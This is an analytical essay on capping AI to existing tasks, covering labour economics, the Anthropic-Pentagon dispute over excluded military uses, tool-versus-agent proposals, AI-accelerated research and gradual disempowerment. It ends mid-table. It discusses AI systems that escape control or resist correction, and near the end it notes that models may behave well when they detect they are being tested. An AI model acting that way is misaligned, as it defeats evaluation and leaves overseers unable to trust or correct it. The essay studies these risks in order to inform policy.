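Suppose the row runs from 0 to 1 and machines do everything up to 0.4, so workers receive 60 per cent of income. If machines then take over tasks up to 0.6, workers' share falls to 40 per cent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this displacement. Machines also raise output, so wages don't have to fall, but output per worker would have to grow by half to keep them level. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces won't raise output that much. If people meanwhile invent enough new tasks to move $N$ from 1 to 1.2, workers' share returns to 60 per cent.

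A substitution-only cap lets $I$ rise but holds $N$ still, at least for new tasks that need AI. It therefore allows displacement but blocks much of what has offset it in the past. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement reduced the demand for labour by about 0.48 per cent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 per cent, so the two almost cancelled out. From 1987 to 2017, the figures were 0.70 and 0.35 per cent. Over those thirty years, the difference reduced labour demand by about 10 per cent, before counting the gains from higher output. With no new tasks, the reduction would have been nearly 20 per cent.

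Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these numbers from changes in labour's share of income within industries, so other causes, such as firms gaining power over their workers, may have affected them. Job titles provide more direct evidence. *New Frontiers* (David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues, 2024) compared the US Census Bureau's lists of job titles over eight decades and found that about six in ten workers in 2018 had jobs that did not exist as separate titles in 1940. Mental-health counsellors had appeared by 1970, for example, and wind turbine technicians by 2010. It also matched the titles with patents and found that new titles appeared mostly in occupations where inventions made workers' output more useful, not where inventions took over workers' tasks. Some new titles are probably old jobs under new names, but renaming does not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of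 invention.

Erik Brynjolfsson, whose research on computers in firms found large gains from redesigning work, makes a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022), named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson thinks researchers, managers and governments already have too much incentive to build machines that imitate people, because such machines replace workers and weaken their bargaining power. The trap is that workers who lose this power may have no way to get it back. He imagines that an inventor had automated every job in ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots, tunics and leisure, but no vaccines or aircraft. A substitution-only cap with ancient Greece as its baseline would have had this result by design.

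### Could new work come without AI?

People could still invent tasks for themselves, because the cap restricts only AI. The census lists also added sommeliers, whose work depends very little on new technology. Autor and colleagues found that rising demand for a service also creates new kinds of work. Replacement creates some too, such as checking each draft, which takes a clerk at the imaginary bank nine minutes.

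The cap might even protect new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people are better than machines at the newest tasks, at least for a time. This was reasonable for electric motors and early computers, because engineers needed years to automate a newly invented job. A general-purpose model might learn a new task within weeks. Then $I$ would rise almost as fast as $N$, and new tasks would do little to raise wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled an economy in which machines can eventually do everything people can, and found that wages may rise at first and then collapse. In such an economy, a rule that reserved new activities for people might be one of the few things supporting their wages.

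So how much the cap hurts workers depends on whether AI would help them do new tasks or do those tasks for them. At the bank, clerks could still telephone customers about their mortgages, but they would have to find the right ones by reading old letters themselves. If this is too slow to be worth doing, the cap has prevented a new job, unless the bank would otherwise have had the model both find the customers and call them.

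### What people would go without

Customers also lose out when a cap blocks something useful, although they seldom know it. In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to its poorest people during the pandemic, but had no up-to-date record of who they were. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Emily Aiken, Suzanne Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers surveyed thousands of people, trained a model to relate their answers to patterns in their mobile phone records, and used it to estimate how poor other subscribers were. The programme then sent money to the poorest through their phones.

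Governments have always had to decide who receives aid, but no official had ever gone through a whole region's call records to guess each person's income. The model that did this in Togo wrongly left out 4 to 21 per cent fewer poor people than the government's main alternative, which was to choose recipients by where they lived. Aiken and colleagues estimate that the model made 9 to 35 per cent more of these errors than a complete register of households would have, but Togo had no such register and couldn't build one in time.

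A substitution-only cap would probably have forbidden this use of phone records, and some people would have gone without money in a crisis. The same method could also help a government find its critics, which is the kind of unforeseen use a cap is meant to prevent. A cap can't separate the two uses in advance, and its mistakes are not equally visible. People may find out and complain if officials misuse their phone records, but a family that never received a payment because nobody built the model has no specific act to complain about.

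### Two banks under one cap

Suppose the imaginary bank, now Bank A, has one rival, Bank B. Both have promised to use AI only for existing tasks. Either could break the promise by having its model search customers' correspondence and send tempting mortgage offers to people who seem short of money. The table gives invented annual profits for each combination of keeping and breaking the promise.

| | Bank B keeps the cap | Bank B breaks the cap |
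|---|---|---|
| **Bank A keeps the cap** | A: £10 million, B: £10 million | A: £4 million, B: £14 million |
| **Bank A breaks the cap** | A: £14 million, B: £4 million | A: £7 million, B: £7 million |

A bank that breaks the cap alone takes customers from its rival. If both break it, neither gains customers, and both pay for the new system and for cheaper loans. Both banks therefore prefer both keeping the cap (top left) to both breaking it (bottom right). But if Bank B keeps the cap, Bank A earns £4 million more by breaking it, and if Bank B breaks it, Bank A still earns £3 million more by breaking it too. Bank B faces the same choice, so in this prisoner's dilemma both break the cap, and each ends up £3 million worse off than if both had kept it.

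The banks might both keep to the cap if they expect to compete for years. A bank that breaks it gains £4 million in the first year, but if its rival follows, it loses £3 million in every later year and is behind by the end of the third. That prospect deters a bank only if its rival would notice the breach. A bank can hide a new use of its own correspondence for a long time, and it gains another £4 million each year it does so.

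A regulator can use fines to give each bank a reason to keep the cap whatever the other does, but the expected penalty has to exceed £4 million. If the regulator has a one in five chance of catching a breach, the fine must be more than £20 million, and if the chance is one in twenty, more than £80 million. If the expected penalty is only £3.5 million, it still pays to be the only bank that breaks the cap but not to be the second, so one bank breaks it and the other doesn't.

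An insurer could have the same effect without catching anyone, because it can inspect the software's permissions before it sells a policy. It might charge a bank £5 million more a year if the software lets the model read old letters. But insurers set prices by the claims they expect to pay, so an insurer would have no reason to charge extra if the mortgage offers changed the whole housing market but led to no lawsuits.

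The banks could also rely on a shared gatekeeper, such as a company that supplies models to both. If the supplier blocks the search for everyone, both banks earn £10 million and neither has to trust the other. But the supplier could then sell exemptions. Bank A would pay up to £4 million a year for one, and Bank B would then pay up to £3 million to catch up. The supplier could earn up to £7 million by lifting the block, even though both banks wanted to keep it.

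This assumes that the banks would be better off if everyone kept the cap. If the new activity brought in so much business that both could earn £12 million by breaking the cap, there would be no dilemma. Both would want it removed, as most companies wanted the ban on commercial traffic on NSFNET removed.

### When a customer can change supplier

A supplier's block also fails if customers can go elsewhere. They can choose a competitor or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no supplier can refuse a request. In December 2026, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best public ones.

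The gap may be wider for a particular job, but for many uses it hardly matters. A bank that wanted to search its old letters could do it well enough with the best model from the previous summer. Closed models keep more of an advantage when a customer needs the best performance, or when security concerns rule out Chinese models, which include many of the leading open-weight models.

The US military has rejected a supplier's limits more openly than any other customer, even though an army has both of these needs and so should depend on its supplier more than a bank does.

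### The Pentagon and two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms. Anthropic gave the military more freedom than it gave ordinary customers, and allowed it to use Claude for work such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence. But it always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These exclusions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

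In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but not those two. The remaining terms were almost the opposite of a substitution-only cap, since they allowed nearly everything and named the exceptions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered similar wording in all the department's contracts for buying AI services.

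Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that Claude was essential, although the first treated it as a danger to national security.

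Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Formal designations followed in early March. The government usually reserves such designations for foreign adversaries, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). On 4 March the department's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

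### The case for each side

Anthropic defended the two exclusions on different grounds. It did not think Claude was reliable enough to operate weapons without a person, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Surveillance law, like the rules on complaints, may depend on how slowly people work. An agency that needs an analyst for each person's records can watch only a limited number of people, but with a model it can analyze everyone's records.

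The Pentagon mainly argued that the government should decide, not a software company. Congress and the courts determine what the military may lawfully do, and voters can remove a president but not the head of a company. In a four-page memorandum, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He later said the company had offered to consider exceptions to its two limits, but that officials would have had to call and ask in real time.

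One incident added to the distrust. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which, according to press reports, was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

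Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, put the argument more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier staying in a critical system while keeping control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be certain what the system will do.

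This is a reasonable objection to any limit that a supplier enforces at its own discretion. It is weaker against limits on two uses named in advance in a contract, since the department knew about both limits when it started using Claude and raised no security concern about them for more than a year.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, which violated its right to free speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her court concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no real evidence that Anthropic would. The company cannot alter or shut down a model already running on the military's systems.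 The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and she did not say that it had to accept the two exclusions. Outlook Business reports that her ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to keep using Claude.

The second law dates from 2018, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under it. The court upheld the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the law as covering any supplier who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good intentions. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," according to the opinion as quoted in Bot Mutiny.

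Katsas did not dispute that Anthropic lacks a remote switch. He answered that the military needs new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic decides in training what each one will refuse to do. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that, according to the opinion, restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin had also considered that case, and noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

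Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate and deceptive interference. In her view, Congress did not mean it to apply to a company that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

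The two rulings disagree more about the facts than about the law. Katsas wrote that he did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin found that the government had acted because of what Anthropic said in public, while Katsas found that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. If Katsas is right, the case is even more relevant to scope caps, because a supplier can be excluded just for insisting on one.

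The majority's point about new versions is sound, since anyone who wants the latest model has to accept how its maker trained it. But that is true of every AI company. Rao herself called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon could have dealt with the two exclusions by letting its contract with Anthropic end. Katsas accepted that it needed to go further because many contractors had built Claude into their own products, and checking every use would have been slow and expensive. That explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its systems, but not why Hegseth first tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, an order that Lin blocked.

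On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former officials supported the request. Vincent reports that they argued the department had announced the penalty on social media before doing any work to justify it, and had never explained why it should be able to conduct mass surveillance at home. Many had held senior posts under presidents of both parties, though the best known, including Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, served Democrats.

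Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as open in mid-November.

### How quickly the Pentagon replaced Claude

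The Pentagon moved away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's statement on 10 September that about 90 per cent of the military's classified AI work had already moved to other suppliers. By then, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had also joined Google's Gemini on the department's general AI portal, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). In early October, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (Prensa Libre, 2026), a BBC report in Spanish, confirmed that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

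The change took about seven months for a customer that had relied on a single company's model in its classified systems. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a contractor that had built Claude into its military software, said the change had no operational impact. Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so, but Michael also claimed that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better and found Grok much faster. He said that depending on one supplier had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

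Anthropic's refusal therefore determined what Anthropic would sell, but had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do. Anthropic says the designation that followed cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. This resembles the case in the table where one bank keeps the cap and its rival takes the customers. Amodei, whose rival had just won the work, told his staff that the safeguards OpenAI had reportedly agreed to were "safety theater".

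Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, while their employers supplied the models that replaced Claude. If every leading supplier had insisted on the same two exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use an open-weight model or build its own. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used any model for either excluded purpose, so the limits might have changed only who decided how the models could be used.

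Congress could settle that question by writing the two exclusions into law. They would then apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself, and Hegseth could not object that a private company was overruling an elected government. The exclusions would also no longer depend on one company's willingness to lose money.

### Limits that companies withdrew themselves

OpenAI and Google had once set stricter limits than Anthropic. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words in a rewrite that it said would make the policy clearer. The news site The Intercept noticed the change a few days later. The new version still prohibited customers from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as tools to protect important software from attack. In December 2024 it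 announced a partnership with the weapons maker Anduril to improve defences against drones.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In response, Google decided not to renew its contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025. In a blog post about the change, senior executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

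Each company had made these promises on its own and could withdraw them without anyone else's agreement, much as the Home Office could loosen its own rule on Tasers. Companies may have had reasons besides competition for withdrawing them. Executives may sincerely have changed their minds about military work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a ban on everything military also excluded uses that few people would oppose, such as helping veterans with paperwork. Anthropic loosened its terms for the military too, though it kept two exclusions. But as more companies accepted military work, those that kept limits lost more business, and their limits prevented less.

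Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir became a main contractor, and the programme grew into the Maven Smart System, which later used Claude to analyse intelligence. By September 2026 the Pentagon had replaced Claude there as well, and soldiers were using ChatGPT and Grok.

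## Which risks from advanced AI would such limits reduce?

Anthropic excluded two uses because it thought they were dangerous. A substitution-only cap instead excludes any task that people weren't already doing. This allows many dangerous tasks and excludes many harmless ones, so the cap reduces a risk only where the danger comes from a task being new. How much of the danger comes from new tasks varies a good deal between misuse, accidents, AI systems that escape human control, and a slow loss of human influence over institutions that no longer need people.

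### Misuse and accidents

Limiting AI to existing tasks would probably do little to reduce fraud, blackmail and propaganda, which are old activities carried out through ordinary tasks. A fraudster who wants a customer's password needs a polite letter about a disputed fee, which a bank's model might write all day. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish a marketer's request from a password thief's, so the paper favours defences at a later stage, such as email filters.

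Criminals can avoid a cap by using an open-weight model. It is more useful against an insider or intruder who takes over an organisation's own system. If a bank uses a model to read letters and enforces its list of allowed tasks through permissions, someone who hijacks the model can read one letter at a time but can't touch an account. Help with a new biological weapon would count as a new activity, but the law already forbids it. That risk depends on whether the model has the knowledge and who can get at it.

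Caps help most with accidents, because a short list of tasks can be tested. By the statistical rule that applied to Utah's prescriptions, a tester who wants to be fairly sure that serious mistakes occur in fewer than one case in 1,000 needs about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake. Testing the bank's four kinds of letter to that standard would take 12,000 checked drafts, or little more than a month's post, while testing a model that may do any of the 2,087 work activities that Gao and Huang counted would take more than six million cases.

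Limiting AI to existing tasks also makes liability simpler. An ombudsman knows what a careless reply to a complaint looks like. But if a bank's model writes unprompted to a customer who then panics and sells her house, nobody has yet settled what a careful bank would have done.

A cap limiting AI to existing tasks would still let it take over air traffic control or anaesthesia immediately, since both are existing tasks. The EU's AI Act, which bases its rules on how much harm a bad decision could do, is a better guide to accident risk than a rule based on whether a task is new.

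### Proposals to build tools

Some researchers fear that a sufficiently capable AI system would pursue goals its owners never intended and resist correction. Limiting AI to existing tasks would do little by itself to reduce this risk, since those tasks include running computer networks, moving money and commanding soldiers. The proposals most similar to this limit mostly restrict something other than the tasks AI may do.

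In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example, which *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would work out the best action in the same way and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could operate as a tool, and according to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he said this should be "our default picture" of it. His proposal limits the AI's autonomy but lets users ask about any subject, including activities nobody has tried before, as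 long as a person takes the action.

*Limited AGI*, an encyclopaedia entry by Eliezer Yudkowsky last updated in 2017, considers an AGI that pursues one limited goal at a time for its user. Such a system may need only limited powers, so its designers could limit its ability as well as its goals. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Karnofsky had criticised, gives two reasons why this is hard. First, a general system doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes that engineers could strengthen or weaken independently. Second, more power helps with almost any goal, so the system would tend to seek it, and designers would have to suppress that tendency in many different places. The attempts to make models forget everything except medicine ran into the first problem.

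In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposed what he called comprehensive AI services, in which many separate systems would each provide a service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and resources for each job. None would need long-term goals of its own. Each system's scope would be limited, but the whole collection could eventually do everything an AGI could, including develop new services. A cap that let AI only take over existing tasks would forbid it from developing new services.

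Researchers at Convergence Analysis proposed Bounded AI, which mainly limits a system's abilities so that it is too weak outside its own field to cause a catastrophe. They also include a barrier that keeps the system's effects inside its field and a reliable way to interrupt it. They rule out fields that are both dangerous and poorly understood, because setting such bounds requires knowing the field well.

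Aguirre sees the greatest danger in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. *Keep the Future Human* therefore proposes hard global limits that would hold AI's general capability at about the human level. The limits could be raised later if there are strong safety guarantees and the world has discussed the change. They restrict ability first and autonomy second. Aguirre expects the permitted systems to support an enormous industry in medicine, research and consumer products.

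None of the five proposals limits AI according to whether people were already doing a task. Under most of them, the imaginary bank could use its model to find customers who might miss a mortgage payment, as long as a clerk decided whether to write to them. A substitution-only cap would prohibit this fairly mild use but allow an autonomous agent to run the bank's computers.

### The pressure to turn a tool into an agent

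The essayist Gwern Branwen replied to Karnofsky in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His economic argument is that when a machine speeds up part of a process, the slowest remaining step, often the human one, sets the pace. If human approval takes up half the time needed for a trading decision, even an instant program can only double the speed. The clerks' checks slow the imaginary bank's model in the same way.

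The person checking the AI's work may also stop being useful. Gwern describes chess contests between teams of people and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

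The other argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A program that can choose its data, how long to think and which experiments to run learns more than one limited to what people give it. An agent can also do anything a tool can, because it can give advice without acting on it. So Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools on both price and quality, though he accepts that regulation and fear of disasters may slow them down.

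Events since then mostly support Gwern. The chatbots of 2022 and 2023 were close to Karnofsky's tools, because they answered questions and left the user to act. By 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all selling agents that write and run programs, browse websites and operate other software. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about one set of tests, reports that the length of the coding tasks agents could complete was doubling about every three and a half months. Companies could in principle have left this ability unused, but programmers adopted coding agents quickly. Gwern's second argument has held up too. Since 2024 developers have relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and it has made models better at mathematics even when they only give an answer.

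AI has remained a tool where a person has to sign for the result. An AI scribe drafts a medical note, for example, but the doctor is legally responsible for it and still has to approve it. Yet Utah already lets AI renew some prescriptions without a doctor, and it is hard to see why notes should be harder to hand over to AI than prescription renewals.

Karnofsky was right that developers can separate working out an action from carrying it out. But if only an AI's permissions stop it from acting, its owner can remove that limit as easily as they set it.

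A tool can also have large effects without being an agent. Drivers use navigation apps for journeys they were already making. Gwern points out that the apps only give advice, but so many drivers follow it that traffic changes, and residents of Los Angeles have blamed the apps for sending cars down their streets.

### AI research is an existing task

People at AI companies already write training code, run experiments, look for bugs and compare results. A cap that limits AI to existing tasks would still let it do all of this work, which may be the use of AI with the largest consequences.

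METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It saw internal performance data, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

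METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check that evidence.

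A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out step by step. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into training and on how efficiently the developer's methods use it. Suppose each once supplied half of the growth. If computing keeps growing at its old rate and total growth doubles, better methods have to supply three times as much as before. Methods in turn depend on researchers' labour and on computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

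$$\text{progress in methods} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{computing for experiments}}$$

If computing for experiments stays the same, tripling progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but raises her guess to about ten because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Ten is a rough figure, because the calculation squares METR's starting estimate and so magnifies any error in it. Anthropic staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

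Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from the models it had by 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's amended securities filing of 10 November says the company has met the threshold because of what it expects from future models.

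A cap on AI's tasks is supposed to give institutions time to adjust. Using AI to speed up AI research takes that time away, even though an advocate of the cap could argue that faster research is still an existing task. If developers replace their models faster than researchers can study them, the findings available to regulators will always describe models that are no longer in use.

A more convincing limit would make an exception for AI research and forbid the use of AI in it, as Anthropic's contract forbade two military uses. Only a few companies train the leading models, which makes them easier to supervise than millions of office workers. Supervision would still be difficult, because a program for training an AI model looks much like any other program and the work takes place inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone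 who looked only at publicly released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed. The acceleration became clear when METR included internal models, which a cap on the products that companies sell would not have covered.

The amount of computing used for experiments is easier to measure than their purpose, so a cap on computing may suit AI research better than a limit based on purpose. If labour and computing matter equally, as Cotra assumes, halving the computing for experiments would slow progress in methods by about 29 per cent. A company could partly make up for this by giving its AI researchers more time to choose experiments.

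Either rule would also slow research on making AI safe, another existing task that AI could speed up. The proposal for bounded AI allows some of this slowdown, since it would leave safety research as a whole to people and let AI do only the parts that someone can reliably check. That limit seems reasonable while the effects of automated research are so uncertain, but it doesn't depend on which tasks people were already doing.

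### Losing influence one job at a time

An exception can deal with AI research because it is a single activity carried out in a few companies. A second objection concerns AI replacing people in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system rebels and there is no sudden leap in AI ability.

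Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think a less noticed reason matters more, which is that these institutions can't run without people. Firms need workers, who earn about 60 per cent of American national income and spend it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Countries that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when governments need people less, since a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

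At the imaginary bank, forty clerks once read every complaint. If the directors had introduced an illegal fee, forty people would have known, and some might have refused to defend it or called a journalist. Ten clerks who spend nine minutes checking each draft are easier to replace and have less time to notice such a fee. The bank has lost an unplanned safeguard, which the directors would not think to preserve because it would not appear in any list of the clerks' tasks.

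The same could happen in many institutions at once. Kulveit and colleagues expect the changes to reinforce one another, as companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A substitution-only cap would permit all of these replacements, including those of tax inspectors, judges and soldiers, but it would stop AI from helping citizens do something new, such as checking every contract their government signs.

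Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's autonomy in particular fields and limiting its ownership of property. These rules would keep people in existing roles, which is nearly the opposite of limiting AI to existing tasks. But Kulveit and colleagues expect the rules to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more money a limit costs, the more reason people have to get round it.

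The cap would reserve new activities for people, which could keep them needed. As with wages, this depends on whether people can do such work without AI. Their political influence also depends on the kind of work, because a government that no longer needs human soldiers or tax inspectors has less reason to listen to people whose jobs matter less to its power.

Another response is to support people's incomes. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path on which AI pushes people out of paid work until they can't afford to live. It concludes that much of the remedy has to come afterwards, through managing AI's place in society and meeting people's needs. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that citizens who live on state payments become more dependent on the state at a time when it relies less on them.

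Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would let things go so far. He objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. People organise, go on strike and change governments, and they often act on what they expect as much as on what has happened. For example, customers who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

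This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth or inevitable. It gives less reason to hope that a cap will keep AI's wider effects small. If workers resist because AI is taking over existing jobs, the conflict is itself a second-order effect of what the cap allows. Jedlička thinks such conflicts could cause the largest disruptions and might begin before the most advanced AI exists.

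The Danish payroll records showed almost no change up to 2024, but they don't measure whether an employer would still listen to its staff. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking this more directly, for instance by measuring what fraction of large corporate decisions AI systems make. Without such measurements, regulators could see a cap working as written and not notice that people were losing influence.

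### Keeping the old way open

The best argument for a cap is the Collingridge dilemma, which applies even if existing tasks are not safe. David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

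Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this problem, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could easily correct if they turned out badly. Limiting AI to existing tasks can be such a decision. If the bank uses its model to answer only four kinds of letter and customers hate the replies, it has to fix only those four uses.

It is much less clear whether a *substitution-only* cap keeps decisions reversible. The bank could simply stop sending the unprompted mortgage letters, but it would have to hire and train thirty people to undo the replacement of its clerks, and after a few years it might have nobody left who could teach them. Replacing an old method becomes hard to reverse as soon as the old method is gone, while a new activity becomes hard to reverse once people rely on it.

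The bank could therefore keep part of the old system running. If clerks still answered a tenth of the original 10,000 letters without the model, each letter would take 36 minutes instead of nine. That would add 450 hours of work a month, enough for three clerks, but the bank would keep staff who knew how to do the job. If it chose the letters at random, it would also have a comparison group, which Trilliant Health lacked when it tried to find out how AI scribes had affected medical bills.

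### Widening the limit on evidence

A regulator could keep the baseline current by starting with a short list of permitted tasks and lengthening it as evidence comes in. The FDA's change plans, Utah's 250 reviewed renewals and Waymo's growing map work roughly like this, but each mainly concerns whether the system does its own job safely.

To contain wider effects, a regulator would also have to ask for different evidence. Before adding mortgage letters to the model's tasks, for instance, the bank might have to show how many more complaints had reached the ombudsman since it started using the model, what the former clerks were doing now, and whether loan officers had begun to rely on the model's wording. The regulator should decide in advance which results would stop the expansion, because otherwise the bank can explain away whatever it finds.

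Widening the list of permitted uses step by step is biased toward growth, because no step removes a use. A bank that has paid for a new use will argue to keep it, and the people who might have benefited from a refusal won't know to object. It would help if permissions expired. If approval for each kind of letter lapsed after two years, the bank would have to make its case again with better data, and the list would shrink if nobody acted.

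Some effects will appear too late for any such schedule to catch. Factory owners took about forty years to reorganise their work around electric motors, and no trial will last that long. A step can also look safe because a model behaved well after detecting that it was being tested. Trials therefore give the strongest evidence about ordinary mistakes, and the weakest about loss of control and the slow changes that worry Kulveit and colleagues.

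### How other limits compare

The table gives a rough judgment of what each kind of limit would do if people obeyed it.

| Limit | Misuse | Accidents | Loss of control | Loss of human influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
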